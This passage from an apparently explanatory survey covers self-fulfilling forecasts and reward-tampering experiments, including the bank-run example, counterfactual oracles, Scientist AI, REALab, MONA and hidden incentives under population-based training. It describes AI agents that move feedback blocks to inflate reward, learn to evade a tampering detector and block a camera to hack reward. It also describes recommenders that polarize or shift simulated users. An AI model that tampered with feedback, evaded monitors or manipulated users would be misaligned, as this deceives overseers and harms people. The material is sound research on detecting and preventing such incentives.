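Now suppose the restaurant fills with probability 3p² − 2p³. The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the first forecast is 0.6, retraining gives 0.648, 0.716, 0.803, 0.899 and so on towards 1. If it is 0.4, the forecasts fall towards 0. Small steps with a stop-gradient lead to the same two endpoints. The forecast 0.5 is accurate but unstable, because the response curve has a slope of 1.5 there. A forecast of 0.51 makes the probability of filling about 0.515, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts keep moving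 away from 0.5.

So the starting point determines whether the restaurant ends up always full or always empty, although training never rewards the forecaster for causing either. Removing the stop-gradient wouldn't change the result in this example. The total loss is 4p²(1 − p)², so a learner that follows the full derivative also goes to 1 from any start above 0.5 and to 0 from any start below it.

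A bank run shows a case where the block does matter. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is p, the probability of a run is

$$p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

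The fixed points, where the forecast probability of a run equals the actual probability, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, forecasting a run with certainty gives the lowest expected loss. A run then happens 94.6% of the time, for a loss of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 0.1. A predictor that optimizes its total score would therefore make this forecast and usually cause a run. With a stop-gradient, training reaches 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and 0.9 from any start above it. This removes the incentive to cause a run, but training that starts above 0.6 still ends at a forecast that makes a run 90% likely.

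### Results about scoring rules and stop-gradients

Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a better scoring rule could remove the problem without a stop-gradient. They study strictly proper rules, which give an honest forecast the best expected score when forecasts can't affect outcomes. Squared error and the logarithmic loss used to train language models are both strictly proper. For every such rule, they construct a world with a single fixed point and another forecast that scores higher than it. They also prove that, if the response is a smooth random function satisfying mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts that assign some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

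The error can be large even when the influence is small. With two outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by up to half the slope of the true probability's response to the forecast. For example, if raising the forecast by 1 percentage point raises the true probability by 0.2 points, the forecast can be off by 10 points. In simulations, the bound is tight for slopes up to 0.5.

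When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, some scoring rules make this error as small as the designer likes. But these rules have to penalize mistakes at some probabilities exponentially more than at others, so a model trained with one might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A designer who wants accurate forecasts in general therefore has to change what the training gives credit for.

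The results for stop-gradients come from the 2023 post by Treutlein and Hudson, which Oesterheld and colleagues extended to more outcomes. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If the rule is also smooth and sufficiently curved, the stop-gradient derivative is zero only at fixed points, so training can't settle on an inaccurate forecast between 0 and 1. Training that starts close enough to a fixed point converges to it if the response there is less steep than γ/β, where γ/β is now the ratio of the scoring rule's lowest curvature to its highest at that point. For squared error the ratio is 1, which is why training that starts near 0.5 converges to it in the linear example but not in the cubic one.

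Other procedures also lead to fixed points if they take the outcomes as given. Stuart Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle minimizes its average loss on past outcomes, and if its forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point. No-regret learners are another example. A learner's regret compares its forecasts with the best forecasts for the outcomes that its own announcements produced. Treutlein and Hudson prove, under technical conditions, that the learner's average regret vanishes exactly when its average error does, although its forecasts may keep moving between fixed points. In a prediction market where every trader is small, the equilibrium forecast lies close to a fixed point, because nobody gains much by moving the price, whereas a large trader can.

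The protection depends on the training method. A learner that tries forecasts at random and then picks the one with the highest average score will find the optimal forecast, because the averages include each forecast's effect on the outcome. Selecting learning algorithms by their accumulated scores can have the same result. Where scores aren't differentiable, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using decoupled approval, in which the announced forecast is the action and a separately sampled forecast is the query.

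### When the search for a fixed point shapes the outcome

Treutlein and Hudson also consider a predictor trained only on historical data, which its forecasts could not have influenced. It might learn an accurate model of the world and match its forecasts to that model. Once people start acting on its forecasts, each candidate forecast changes what the model predicts, so the forecast has to change to match. They describe this as a game in which one part of the system chooses a forecast to fit the beliefs and another updates the beliefs to fit the forecast, and the only equilibria are fixed points.

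They warn that such a system may optimize outcomes to find a fixed point. Training gives it no incentive to favor one outcome over another, but searching for an announcement that would come true involves comparing possible futures. In the bank example, the search could find 0.1 or 0.9, and whichever the system announced would become the real probability of a run.

Treutlein and Hudson think the safest predictors would forecast only things they cannot influence. If a predictor does have influence, they prefer one trained with a stop-gradient, because its forecasts are accurate and training doesn't select the fixed point to serve a goal. People could then ask it only questions with a single, safe fixed point, although they would need to know the response curve to identify those questions.

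### Counterfactual oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who collected the indifference methods, proposed another remedy in 2017. In this literature an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and a counterfactual oracle is trained only on answers that nobody read. For each question:

1. The oracle writes its forecast p to a sealed file.
2. A random draw decides whether the file stays sealed, which happens with a small probability.
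3. If it stays sealed, nobody reads the forecast. People wait for the outcome y, and training uses the loss (p − y)².
4. Otherwise people read the forecast and act on it, and training ignores the result.

The oracle can't tell in advance whether anyone will read its answer, so it gives the same answer either way. It minimizes its loss by reporting the probability the event would have if nobody read the answer. Influencing readers doesn't affect that loss.

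In the first restaurant example, the restaurant fills with probability 0.3 when there is no announcement. The table compares the three approaches after people have read the forecast.

| Training | Forecast | Real probability after the announcement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Stop-gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.226 |

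The counterfactual oracle accurately forecasts what would happen without its forecast, so the forecast becomes wrong when people use it. This does little harm if readers barely react, but it is a serious limitation if they react strongly, which is also when the protection matters most.

If one file in a hundred stays sealed, the oracle gets only one training example per hundred questions, and people go without the sealed answer. They can't seal only the unimportant files, because the oracle might then answer the important questions differently. Sealing more files gives more training data but makes the oracle less useful.

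The guarantee can also fail if someone reads a sealed file or the oracle finds a way to influence the draw. If several copies of the oracle answer the same question, one copy's sealed forecast may be scored in a world where people have read an identical forecast from another copy. An answer that people read today can also make tomorrow's sealed questions easier, so training has to credit each answer only for its own question. If an organization relies on the oracle for every decision, a sealed file may itself cause disruption, and the forecast then describes a world in which the organization has to manage without a forecast.

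Another option is to ask for a separate forecast for each response that people might choose. Oesterheld and colleagues note that this creates a new incentive to misreport, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. Suppose project A would succeed with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1, and a manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster is scored on A, with an expected loss of 0.24. If it instead gives A a 5% chance, the manager picks B, the expected loss falls to 0.09, and the false forecast for A is never tested.

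### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose keeping all results of deployment out of training. Their design, Scientist AI, centres on a predictor that estimates the probability of a statement in a given context. The predictor starts from a broad prior over causal models of the world, and its target is the Bayesian posterior obtained by updating this prior on a fixed dataset.

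The dataset separates observations from communication. It records measurements and proofs as facts, but it records a claim only as something a particular person or organization said, and leaves the predictor to judge whether it is true. The aim is for the predictor to explain the goals and opinions in human writing without adopting them.

Consequence-invariant training adds the requirement that the objective, the update rule and the choice between saved versions of the model not reward or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rules out both reinforcement learning from later outcomes and choosing the saved version that proved most accurate after deployment. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but as Lu and Bengio (2026) explain in *AI Safety*, causing them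 doesn't improve its training objective.

Records from deployment may enter a larger dataset for a later training run, and over several runs this resembles repeated retraining. Each run treats its data as fixed, so training doesn't reward the predictor for steering outcomes. Its forecasts can still drift towards a self-fulfilling extreme if it doesn't account for its own influence.

Bengio and colleagues therefore train the predictor to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a particular forecast. Ordinary code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then looks for a forecast q that satisfies

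$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \text{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

Here Q is the predictor's estimate for statement y in context x, and "do" marks the release as an intervention. If several forecasts qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as a lower predicted probability of harm. If none qualifies, it can release the one that comes closest to qualifying. In the bank example, the scaffold would release 0.1 instead of 0.9. Code that people can inspect now chooses the outcome, but the choice is only as good as the criteria and the predictor's estimates of harm.

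The scaffold also needs the response curve, which the predictor has to learn from the fixed dataset. The two restaurant examples, 0.1 + 0.8p and 3p² − 2p³, both give 0.5 when the forecast p is 0.5. Records from a period when every forecast was 0.5 therefore fit both curves equally well, although the first has one fixed point and the second has three. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

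### What invariance rules out

The formal version of the requirement is a symmetry condition. It applies to any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping left and right where the two are equally likely. The objective must give a predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same loss, and the updates must treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior has a matching symmetry.

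One example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. It moves right with whatever probability the predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor required only to be accurate could therefore steer the marker towards any position. To steer it towards 10, the predictor would announce 3/4 at both 5 and −5. But an invariant predictor that announces 3/4 at 5 must announce 1/4 at −5, its mirror image, so it can't steer towards 10 from both positions. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

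The protection therefore covers only what the symmetries cover. If the past already determines an event, no relabelling changes it, so the requirement rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues also require invariance only of the training process, because a network's errors are asymmetric from the start. They say the property is hard to test from a model's behaviour.

### The safety bound

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues consider a harm that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a guardrail that withholds any answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of that harm too much. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind this guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of the harm beyond a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

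$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are sorted into bands of similar loss. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous result would be at most one in a million.

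The proof takes a few lines of algebra, and the hard part is showing that C and R are small. The argument that R is small is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. To harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, for example, a predictor might have to misjudge 100 risky replies for each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence seems unlikely, because one mistaken belief about how vulnerable people respond could produce all the errors. They also acknowledge in an appendix that the argument can fail if the dangerous errors lie in directions where the loss barely changes.

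Consequence-invariance is a reason to expect C to be small, but it doesn't prove that it is. No training signal depends on the effects of deployment, so training could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link with something it does respond to, such as how well a predictor fits the data. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

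The bound also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, so it doesn't protect against dangers that the dataset doesn't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power, hostile queries, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for sorting facts from claims but give no finished algorithm and report no experiments.

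### Criticism of the Scientist AI plan

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online essay about the wider plan, argues that a predictor that doesn't act will fall behind systems that can seek out information. It also makes the theoretical objection that a learner can't tell why two events are correlated without acting or making causal assumptions. Either event may cause the other, both may have a common cause, or the data may have been selected in a misleading way.

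This objection is strongest against a predictor trained only on passive observations. The fixed dataset can include experiments that people or other systems have already run, and the scaffold can run new ones whose results are used in a later training run. But Bengio and colleagues assume, without showing, that a growing dataset will reveal enough about the true causal model. Waiting for the next training run is also slower than learning directly from one's own experiments, so the restriction probably reduces capability somewhat.

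Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio about the plan, reports that critics also doubt the approach will prove as technically solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late to matter because the leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Another common objection is that customers want agents. Bengio believes developers can turn the same honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 proof doesn't extend to such agents, and training the predictor on the results of its own actions would break the invariance that the safety argument relies on.

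## Tampering experiments in simulated worlds

Most proofs about tampering describe an ideal optimizer, or an average update under assumptions that neural networks rarely meet. A real learner may never find the tampering strategy, or may find it and keep to the task anyway. Researchers can test this in simulated worlds, where the program computes both the true reward and the reward the agent receives, and the gap between them measures tampering. The designers of each world decide how easy tampering is, so the measured rates are weak evidence of how often deployed systems would tamper. The experiments are useful for comparing training schemes in the same world.

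### Feedback made of movable blocks

In an ordinary simulator, the agent's actions cannot affect the channel that carries reward to the learning algorithm. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removes that channel. In its 3D world, all feedback passes through objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. The usual object is a register made of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis represents a number. At each step, a program acting as the supervisor writes a value by positioning one block, the offset block, and the agent reads the value from the blocks' positions, which may have changed since.

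Suppose the supervisor writes a reward of 1. If the agent drags the offset block 50 units further from the base block, the reward reads as 51 until the supervisor's next write puts the offset block back. If the agent instead drags the base block 50 units in the opposite direction, every later reading is 50 too high, because the supervisor still positions the offset block relative to the base block's original position.

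Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the value read ever differed from the value written by more than 10. This measure doesn't distinguish an agent that seeks out the blocks from one that bumps into them by accident. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to make this distinction, and advise comparing each agent's tampering and task performance with those of a baseline agent.

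The main task, Unlock Door, takes place in a large room with small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

### What one-step training and decoupling each contribute

Uesato and colleagues trained one baseline agent on the true reward through an ordinary, secure channel. A standard agent received the same reward through the registers, and its actions got credit for later rewards as usual. The remaining agents learned one step at a time from an overseer's approval. The overseer was the baseline agent's neural network for estimating how good each action is, and it scored each action relative to the average of the alternatives. Its scores reflected how to do the task, but they neither rewarded nor punished interference with the registers.

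| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples. It observed rewards roughly 300 times larger than those of an agent with a secure channel.

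One-step training on approval brought most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78% to 26% with Q-learning and to 18% with the policy gradient. When these agents came next to a register while gathering apples, they picked it up or threw it to raise the next score, then went back to the task. Decoupled approval, which trains on the score of a separately sampled query, cut the rates to 12% and 6%. The secure agent's 6% is a reasonable estimate of accidental disturbance. Decoupling therefore removed all the measurable tampering above that level with the policy gradient, and 14 of the 20 percentage points above it with Q-learning.

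The approval agents differ from the standard agent in both horizon and feedback, so either difference, or both, could explain the improvement seen with one-step training. None of the agents learned one step at a time from plain rewards, so the results don't show how much the competent overseer contributed by itself.

Each figure is an average over two training runs that differ only in their random seed, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 points between seeds, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20 points over three seeds. The 12- and 14-point differences from decoupling are well above 3 points, although two runs give only a rough idea of the variation. True returns varied by up to 1, so the policy gradient's 13.4 and 13.7 are indistinguishable.

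The proof about decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes the scores of all queries by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab doesn't satisfy this assumption, so the decoupled agents did better than the theory guarantees. The correction the theory requires for Q-learning also helped. Without it, the decoupled agent tampered in 19% of episodes and had a return of 10.2. They suggest that the correction may work less well in a neural network than in a table of values, which would explain why Q-learning didn't reduce tampering to 6%.

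### When decoupling adds nothing, and when it is essential

On a second task, Seek-Avoid, where the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, decoupling made no visible difference. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but both approval agents without decoupling tampered in 1%, as did the secure agent. This time the overseer had learned its own estimates under a penalty for tampering, so its approval steered the agents away from the registers. With an overseer that didn't account for tampering, agents on this task often tampered. Many real overseers won't recognize the actions that lead to tampering.

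Uesato and colleagues also ran agents in 1,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They made the corruption larger than the true rewards and called a run successful if it reached 80% of the overseer's return. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in every world, while the version without decoupling succeeded in 35%. Transitions in these worlds are random, so almost any action can change the chance of landing in a state that inflates the score, and an agent can't stay away from such states as it can in a large room.

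Imitation gave a different result. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that reads a demonstrator's recommended action from a register and learns to copy it. The agent gathered apples and left the registers alone. But in experiments by Uesato and colleagues, imitation agents that learned through registers earned between a quarter and a half of the return of those with secure feedback. If a block moves, the register shows the wrong action and the agent learns to copy it. Shifting approval scores by a constant does less damage, because the ranking of the actions stays the same.

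### Training against a tampering detector

Developers might also punish tampering directly instead of changing how credit flows. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled examples to recognize tampering. They penalized the agent in proportion to the estimated probability of tampering and ended the episode if that probability passed 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent that had not trained against it. It also reduced the secure agent's tampering rate from 6% to 2%.

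The standard agent still learned to evade the detector. After training against it, the agent tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector. Its true return was 1.2, about the same as without the detector. The agent took longer to learn this than the standard agent without a detector took to learn to tamper, so the penalty could have appeared to work in a test early in training. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with a scheme that removes the incentive to tamper. They add that developers can use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system.

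### Camera Dropbox and the optimization horizon

Camera Dropbox, a small gridworld from *MONA*, allows a finer test of how tampering depends on the training horizon. It is small enough for a program to calculate the best policy for any horizon without trial and error. The agent moves on a 4×4 grid and is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. A camera at the other end of the same row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns 1, each step loses 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode continues after the other box falls in, and the agent can then push in the blocking box too.

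The simulated overseer's approval is the expected total reward of a policy that does the task as intended. The researchers added random noise to this approval to imitate less competent overseers.

Suppose a box is one push from the hole. Pushing it in earns 0.99 and ends the episode. If the agent instead steps away to block the camera, it loses 0.01 and reaches a state that the overseer rates at 0.96, since the intended policy might need four more steps from there. The one-step total is 0.95, so an agent trained with MONA pushes the box in. But a 15-step hack earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 in total, so an agent trained on the whole episode's reward blocks the camera.

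The researchers repeated the calculation with different horizons and levels of noise. Accurate approval let even the one-step agent do the task, and longer horizons made the hack more likely. Noisy approval made the short-sighted agents fail, probably because the overseer's ratings of neighbouring states differ by only a few hundredths, and noise with a standard deviation of, for example, 0.9 hides the differences. Longer horizons compensated by including more of the actual reward, and some gave good performance without hacking even with heavy noise.

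Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. Very noisy approval can therefore be worse than none if the horizon is long enough for the agent to act on it.

The range of safe horizons also depends on how long the hack takes. In one variant with four translucent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead training could credit actions before hacking appeared. *MONA* acknowledges that developers won't usually know how many steps a hack requires, so they have to choose the horizon cautiously.

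These calculations do not involve learning, so the researchers also trained neural networks with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Averaged over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led the network to block the camera, while MONA led it to push in one box. They also applied MONA to a network that always hacked, and it unlearned the hack in about as many steps as MONA needed to teach the task from scratch. Because this network already knew the hack, MONA's success here cannot be explained merely by one-step training making a network less likely to try it.

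### A reproduction with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the results that the MONA researchers released. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent hacked in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the released files and didn't retrain the networks at the original scale, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication.

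Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the probability that it would lead to a hack, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. Hacking did not reappear in any run with learned approval, but the best of these runs achieved the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes.

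This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most configurations had only one seed. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers also penalize hacking explicitly, while MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognize a hack. A stronger test would train the agent for as long as the original experiments did, with an overseer that has never seen the hack.

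### Recommenders that change their simulated users

A recommender system can gain from changing its users' opinions, much as the agent in REALab gains from moving blocks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, but changing a person's opinions fits the definition of manipulation better.

In the causal diagram, recommendations affect readers' opinions, which affect later clicks, but the recommender receives only the clicks as data. If two students click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she likes politics and the other because his friends are in the photos, the system can't distinguish them, although they will probably react differently to an article about national politics.

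Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated political content recommendation to test whether a learner would exploit its influence on users' opinions. A standard Q-learning algorithm consistently learned to polarize the simulated users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new opinions succeeded more reliably. Q-learning's indifference to human overrides does not prevent this, because the algorithm still credits the recommendations that changed users' opinions with the later clicks.

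In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained both one-step and long-horizon recommenders in the same simulated world. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and most users start near 130°. At each step the recommender offers a selection, and the user tends to pick items that match their preferences. The preferences then shift towards whatever the user expects will make future selections more enjoyable, following a model from economics. Users choose less randomly when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there.

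Carroll and colleagues scored the items that users chose in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. This last set of preferences approximates how people would have changed without a recommender. The "penalized" recommenders were trained on all three scores, weighted equally, and the others on only the first.

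| Recommender | Engagement at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| One-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender, but its items had no value when judged by the users' initial preferences. It had moved most users to one region of the circle.

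The one-step recommender moved users towards the same region, though less strongly. Training did not reward it for changing users, but its items were still worth much less by their initial preferences, 1.99 compared with 5.71. Under random recommendations, users' preferences remained more spread out and drifted towards the opposite region. One-step training therefore reduced the shift but did not prevent it, as expected, because it gives a system no incentive to protect users' preferences.

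Among the penalized recommenders, the long-horizon version kept users much closer to their initial preferences than the one-step version did, with a score of 6.21 compared with 3.61. The one-step version did worse because today's recommendation affects what users will want later, and it gets no credit for that effect even when the objective includes it. Protecting preferences also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company whose revenue depends on engagement might not accept.

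Carroll and colleagues chose a simulated world in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they note that not all real settings are like this. The experiment shows that a standard learner can find a manipulative strategy, but it does not measure how strongly real preferences respond to recommendations.

The simulation has direct access to its users' preferences, but developers can't look up those of real users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer preferences from 7,500 records of users' choices. They used it to predict how each recommender would change people. The network's estimate of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender's total score was 8.9, but the true total was 6.3, so the estimate missed part of the harm. Its estimate for the penalized version was still far higher, at 14.9. To infer preferences, the network needed a formula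 for how users choose among items. The estimates remained good when the researchers supplied a somewhat wrong formula, but for real people developers would have to guess the formula and could check it only against the choices people make.

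## Experiments in which selection outside the gradient restores the incentive

One-step training limited tampering and manipulation in these simulated worlds, but a discount factor of zero constrains only the algorithm that updates the network. Developers usually also run training many times with different settings and keep the version with the best results. An outer loop is any process that selects or tunes learners by their results, and the training inside it is the inner loop. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues tested whether an outer loop reveals an incentive that the inner loop hides.

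"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies the incentive to cause auto-induced distributional shift, which is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. If a program that predicts car crashes learns from summer data and then meets snowy roads, its inputs have shifted for reasons outside its control. If a news site's recommendations drive moderate readers away, the recommender has changed its own inputs. Such changes can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and the crashes it warns of become rarer.

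### Population-based training

Their main outer loop was population-based training, a tuning method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. Train many learners in parallel for an interval of T steps, each with its own settings, such as the size of its updates.
2. Score every learner. In the two tests described below, the score is the learner's performance on the last step of the interval.
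3. Overwrite the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters.
4. Change every learner's settings slightly at random, then start the next interval.

Most tuning methods choose only the settings. Population-based training also copies parameters, so it can select directly for any behaviour a learner has picked up, and it selects many times in a single run. A learner that always ranked among the best could roughly double its number of copies at each selection.

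Krueger and colleagues then built two "unit tests", environments simple enough that a learner should find the unwanted strategy if its training responds to the incentive at all. A learner passes if it does not adopt the strategy.

### A wrong prediction that makes the next target easier

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the second was above 0.5, in which case the first is exactly 0.

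Suppose σ² is 1. A learner that always predicts 0 has an expected squared error of 1 on each number, for a total of 2 per step. If it predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, its error there rises to about 1.25, but its error on the first number falls to 0, so the total falls from 2 to about 1.25.

Gradient descent adjusts each prediction using only the error on the current targets, so it moves both predictions to 0 and passes the test. When population-based training was added, with the loss function and inner loop unchanged, learners often predicted more than 0.5 for the second number.

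### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the reinforcement learning test, the agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one, which it can't observe.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Defecting is the intended behaviour because the test checks whether an agent with a discount factor of zero ignores the next step.

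The inner loop, a policy gradient with a discount factor of zero, learned to defect. Having cooperated last time adds 1 to the reward whichever action the agent takes now, so this bonus cancels on average, as corruption does in decoupled approval. Cooperating also immediately reduces the reward by 1/2, and only this reduction affects the expected update.

Population-based training often made the agents cooperate. In both tests, failures were more common with large populations and with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to select. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. A larger population is more likely to include a few learners that already give up present reward, and selection then copies them.

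### Two ways in which selection rewards cooperation

The outer loop may restore the incentive because it measures results over a longer period than the inner loop does. To test this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that follows the policy gradient on the total reward over the last T steps. Agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than 1.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, so it must also work in another way. An agent's current policy probably chose its previous action, so the policy is correlated with the situation the agent faces. An agent that usually cooperates therefore tends to have just cooperated, and it scores better than one that usually defects.

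Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate, with selection after every step and no inner loop. If one learner switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so selection copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. One step later both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0. Selection then replaces defectors with cooperators, and within a few steps all five cooperate again.

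### Q-learning with a discount factor of zero

This correlation can defeat one-step training even without an outer loop. The researchers ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. The agent averaged the rewards it had received for each action, chose the action with the higher average 90% of the time, and otherwise chose at random. In three of five runs it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time.

The agent usually repeats its last action, so most of the rewards it records for defecting are −1/2 and most for cooperating are 0. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the agent would have learned to defect. During a long run of cooperation, occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise the average for defecting until the agent switches. After the switch only the first defection earns 1/2, so the average soon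 falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. In the failing runs both averages stayed near −0.07. The same kind of confounding makes Q-learning fail under decoupled approval.

In a larger set, 10 of 30 runs failed, and failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. All these runs began with a cooperative previous action and an artificial memory of having earned −1/2 by defecting. Without that start, the agent always learned to defect. So a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee one-step behaviour, but these runs aren't evidence that Q-learning often fails in this way.

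*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, uses these results to separate two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit of time that developers have chosen to call an episode, while the incentivized episode is the period over which training actually pressures the model to perform. In the prisoner's dilemma, the intuitive episode is one step, but population-based training makes the incentivized episode longer. The report advises developers to work out the incentivized episode from the details of the algorithm and to check it by experiment.

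### Rotating learners among copies of the environment

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step, so learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator's bonus of 1 then goes to the next learner to arrive, which may be a defector. Cooperating still lowers a learner's own immediate reward by 1/2, but now it raises a competitor's score. Because population-based training compares learners with each other, cooperators fall behind.

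Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of plain training in both tests, and no Q-learning agent ended up cooperating most of the time. The exceptions were small populations with short intervals between selections. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because frequent copying fills a small population with near-identical learners, so the bonus from cooperating often goes to a copy of the cooperator.

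The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. On a real platform, the copies would have to be separate groups of users, and people in different groups might talk to each other.

### The simulated news recommender

The researchers then built a larger test with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, and the recommender predicts which article the reader will choose and puts one article at the top. Readers become more loyal to the site if the top article interests them and less loyal if it doesn't, and loyal types visit more often. Seeing an article at the top also makes that type of reader more interested in its topic. The recommender can therefore change both who visits and what they like.

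The recommender was a small neural network trained by ordinary supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners trained separately with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. They repeated the comparison 20 times.

Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. One type of reader usually came to dominate the audience with or without selection, because the environment guarantees some drift.

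To separate the effect of selection from this drift, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders with and without selection at the same accuracy. Those under selection changed their readers less than the others did when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. That seems plausible, although the changes in readers partly cause the accuracy, since a uniform audience is easier to predict.

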